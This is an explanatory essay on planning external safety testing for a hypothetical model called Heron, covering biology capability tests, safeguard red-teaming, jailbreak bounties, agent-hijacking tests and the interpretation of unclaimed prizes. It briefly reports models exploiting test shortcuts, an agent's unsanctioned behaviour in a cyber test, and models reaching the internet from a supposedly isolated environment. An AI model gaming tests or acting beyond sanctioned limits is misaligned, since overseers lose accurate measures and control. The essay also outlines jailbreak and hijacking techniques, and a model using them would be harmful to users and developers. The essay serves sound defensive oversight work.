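Suppose a developer plans to release a model called Heron in ten weeks. Heron can answer detailed questions about biology, and the developer has added filters to stop it from helping anyone make a weapon. It can also use a computer for its owner, for example to read email, fill in forms and move files. The table shows one sensible way to divide the testing.

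| Question | Who tests | When | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Heron help someone make a biological weapon? | Government staff and certified biologists | Weeks 1–5, with a recheck in week 9 | Safeguards off |
| Do its biological safeguards hold? | Certified red-teamers, then an invitation-only bounty | Weeks 4–9, with the bounty from week 8 | Safeguards on |
| Can a web page hijack its agent? | Certified testers, then an open bounty | Weeks 6–9, with the bounty from release | Isolated test environment, then the public product |
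| Do new flaws appear after release? | Both bounties, with certified testers and government staff for retests | From release | Mostly the public product |

Testers who work with safeguards off would need Tier 3 certification under the illustrative scheme. Nobody issues such a certificate yet, so a developer following this plan today would have to vet the testers itself.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes a similar order, in which developers first measure what a model can do, then add and test safeguards if it crosses a danger threshold. If tests showed that Heron was no more useful to a poisoner than a textbook, the developer could spend less on testing its biological safeguards and more on testing the agent.

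### Can Heron help make a weapon?

This test has to be run with the safeguards off, so it can't be offered as a bounty. The AI Security Institute also asks for a version of the model that will answer any request, and for permission to train it further on particular tasks.

Government staff can use secret intelligence about who might attempt an attack and how, while the certified biologists bring laboratory experience. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how experts tried their own biological scenarios on versions of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 that would answer anything. The experts scored separately how much the model would help a novice and an expert like themselves. Asking for both scores makes experts less likely to underrate advice they already knew.

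Ten weeks is tight, because the institute's most intensive tests take several weeks. Testers can start on an early version. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its assessors did this with o3 before they received the launch candidates. The final version of Heron may behave differently, so the biologists repeat their most worrying tests in week 9.

Getting a workable method out of Heron shows that it has the dangerous capability, but testers who fail to get one may not have tried hard enough. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British test of models' ability to break into practice networks. Raising the limit on tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. A report based on the lower limit would have badly understated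 the danger.

Tests can also overstate what a model can do. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, at a set level of reliability. The estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers threw out successes the model had achieved by exploiting shortcuts in the tests. The report on Heron should therefore say what the testers tried, with what tools and budget, and how they checked the results. Even a good report won't certify Heron as safe, and Britain's AI Safety Institute makes no such claim for its own tests, according to its *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*.

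### Do the safeguards hold?

Certified red-teamers start testing the safeguards while engineers are still building them, so that the two groups can talk. The British institute began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards this way in May 2025, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). The two sides met roughly once a week. The testers attacked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again. Inside access also helped the testers find failures that an outside attacker would have struggled to reproduce.

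By week 8, the red-teamers may have started to share the engineers' blind spots, so the developer offers a prize for a universal jailbreak that works on a fixed list of biology questions. Staff can check a claim quickly by running the attack. But a winning entry would produce dangerous answers, so the developer invites only people it has vetted.

OpenAI invited applications for GPT-5's biology bounty after it had released the model. Heron's developer would do better to start its bounty before release, so that it could fix a winning jailbreak before criminals had access to the model. To do this, it would need a list of vetted people who are ready to begin. OpenAI's continuing programme makes such a list easier to maintain by not asking past applicants to reapply.

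The rules should allow bounty hunters to use software as well as prompts. British testers who found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards had used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a program that inserted the same trick into each message and kept using it after the model blocked a request. A bounty that paid only for a single prompt in a new chat would have excluded that attack, which a serious criminal could use. OpenAI warns that giving testers too large a budget can make a weakness look more serious than it is. The developer should therefore decide which attackers it is worried about and give testers resources similar to theirs.

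The developer and the government should also agree in advance on which findings would delay or stop the release. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The American government, the British institute, private organisations and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Three days after the release, the American government barred foreign nationals from using the model because it had learned that Amazon researchers had got around the safeguards and used Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

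The Amazon finding didn't contradict the earlier result, because the researchers had found a narrow jailbreak, not a universal one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but anyone with access to those models and the Amazon report could check this claim.

Anthropic has since published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. Reviewers score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easy it is to obtain. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. Reviewers can raise that level if they think it understates the risk, but can't lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets 0 whatever its other scores. For example, a jailbreak that made a model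 find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone had a tool that could find it. It would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Heron's developer could draft a similar scale for biology before week 1 and specify which levels would delay a release. Scoring would be harder because no quick scan can show whether a pathogen recipe works.

### Can a web page hijack the agent?

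Once Heron is public, an open bounty is the obvious choice. Tomas, the hypothetical bounty hunter, can test for hijacking with his own accounts and an invented file. He needs no inside access, the test produces nothing dangerous, and the developer's staff can repeat it in minutes. The rules need to protect other companies whose software Heron uses. OpenAI tells hunters to follow those companies' terms when they test its models' connections to outside tools, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026).

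Before release, the developer gives this job to certified testers because they have shown that they can contain an agent. Even specialists make mistakes in containment. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a firm that tests the hacking ability of OpenAI's models, incorrectly set up a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, and the models could reach the public internet. AISI, a government tester, has published an incident report about an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during a routine cyber test. In October 2026, it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

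If the testers make Heron forward a file in 12 of 20 attempts, the developer knows the agent is vulnerable and can make it ask permission before sending anything. Finding nothing in four weeks would be only modestly reassuring, because users will connect Heron to programs the testers never tried.

### Testing after release

The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may discover the most dangerous attacks only after release, when many attackers have access. Attackers' tools also improve. Researchers at the security firm Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to attack OpenAI's public help forum, but struggled to make the attack work consistently. With the newer Claude Opus 5, they had a working attack within about three hours, according to CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems*. The help forum might have passed a test that used the older model, then failed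 one that used the newer model a few weeks later.

Heron's developer should therefore keep the biology bounty running, open the agent bounty on release day, and bring back the certified testers when the risk may have changed. The AI Security Institute suggests retesting after a major update, after a model gains new tools, or after outsiders find a new way to get more capability out of it. Short campaigns can supplement a permanent bounty. For example, OpenAI is planning an AI-powered security sprint with outside researchers (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*).

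Government staff should retest repairs to the biological safeguards, because a failed repair could help someone make a weapon and the developer has a reason to declare the problem solved. CAISI did something similar for Fable 5's cyber safeguards, testing both the old and repaired versions.

### What an unclaimed prize is worth

If someone claims Heron's biology prize, the developer knows the version tested has at least one serious flaw. If nobody claims it, how much that means depends on how many people tried, how hard, and how different their methods were.

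Suppose Heron has a flaw that each tester has a 2% chance of finding and reporting. If 100 testers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

Someone who thought before the bounty that there was a 50% chance of such a flaw should now lower that estimate. There are two ways the prize could have gone unclaimed. Either the flaw exists and everyone missed it, or it doesn't exist and there was nothing to find. The new probability that it exists is

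(0.5 × 0.13) ÷ (0.5 × 0.13 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.12

However, testers who read the same guides and copy the same tricks tend to miss the same flaws. If the 100 testers are equivalent to only 20 independent ones, the chance that all of them miss the flaw is 0.98^20, or about 67%, and the estimate falls only to about 40%. The table shows the effect of different starting beliefs.

| Belief before the bounty | After 100 independent testers | After the equivalent of 20 |
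|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 7% |
| 50% | 12% | 40% |
| 90% | 54% | 86% |

For jailbreaks, the bottom row may be the most realistic. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to them. Anyone who agrees should start out thinking it very likely that some jailbreak exists, and should still think it more likely than not after 100 independent testers have failed to find one.

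The 2% is invented, and a real programme could easily do worse. If most participants log in once and give up, the chance per tester might be 0.2%, and 100 independent testers finding nothing would lower a 50% estimate only to about 45%. The developer could roughly estimate the real chance per tester by planting a weakness and counting how many testers report it. It should at least record how many people made serious attempts and for how long, rather than how many signed up.

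The developer can also recruit people who think differently from one another. A linguist may add more to a group of 20 biologists than another biologist would.

### Signs that a programme is failing

Anyone judging a testing programme can learn a lot from its records. Each warning sign in the table is a reason to investigate rather than proof of failure, because it may have an innocent explanation.

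| Warning sign | Record that would reveal it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Testers never report anything bad | Every test commissioned, with hours spent and unedited findings | The tests covered a narrow question that the model handles well |
| The scope excludes the main risks | The scope of every programme, beside the developer's own list of serious risks | The developer tests those risks privately |
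| Triage is slow | Dates of each report, decision and repair | A sudden flood of reports |
| The same few people do all the testing | Number of active testers, and each one's share of the work and valid findings | Very few people have the skills |
| Nobody retests repairs | Date of each retest, who did it and which new variations they tried | The flaws were trivial |

To check for the first sign, an inspector needs to see the original findings, including those from tests that never led to a publication. Published reports aren't enough. Contract extracts that OpenAI published in 2025 show that assessors need its approval before publishing their research, so outsiders can't know what it has held back.

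The Hacktron case shows how a bounty's scope can leave a gap. The researchers got in through Discourse, the software that runs OpenAI's forum, and used a weakness in OpenAI's login system to reach employees' accounts. OpenAI paid them $6,500 for the flaws in its own systems, but flaws in Discourse were outside its bounty, according to India TV News' *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems*. The exclusion is reasonable because OpenAI can't give strangers permission to attack another company's software, but an intruder would have used the flaws in both. A developer in this position could ask the supplier for permission and hire certified testers to examine the connection between the two systems.

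OpenAI closed the hole within about 14 hours of the report, but one quick repair is weak evidence about a whole programme. Averages can also mislead. If nine reports take a day each and the tenth takes 90 days, the average is about ten days, which obscures the long delay on a report that may have mattered most. An inspector should look at the slowest serious cases.

A developer's own success rate isn't enough to show that a repair works. Anthropic says its new filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't cover variations on the technique. The Decoder notes that the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. An inspector could pick ten closed reports at random and have independent testers try variations on each attack. If variations on three of the attacks work, the developer has been closing reports too early.
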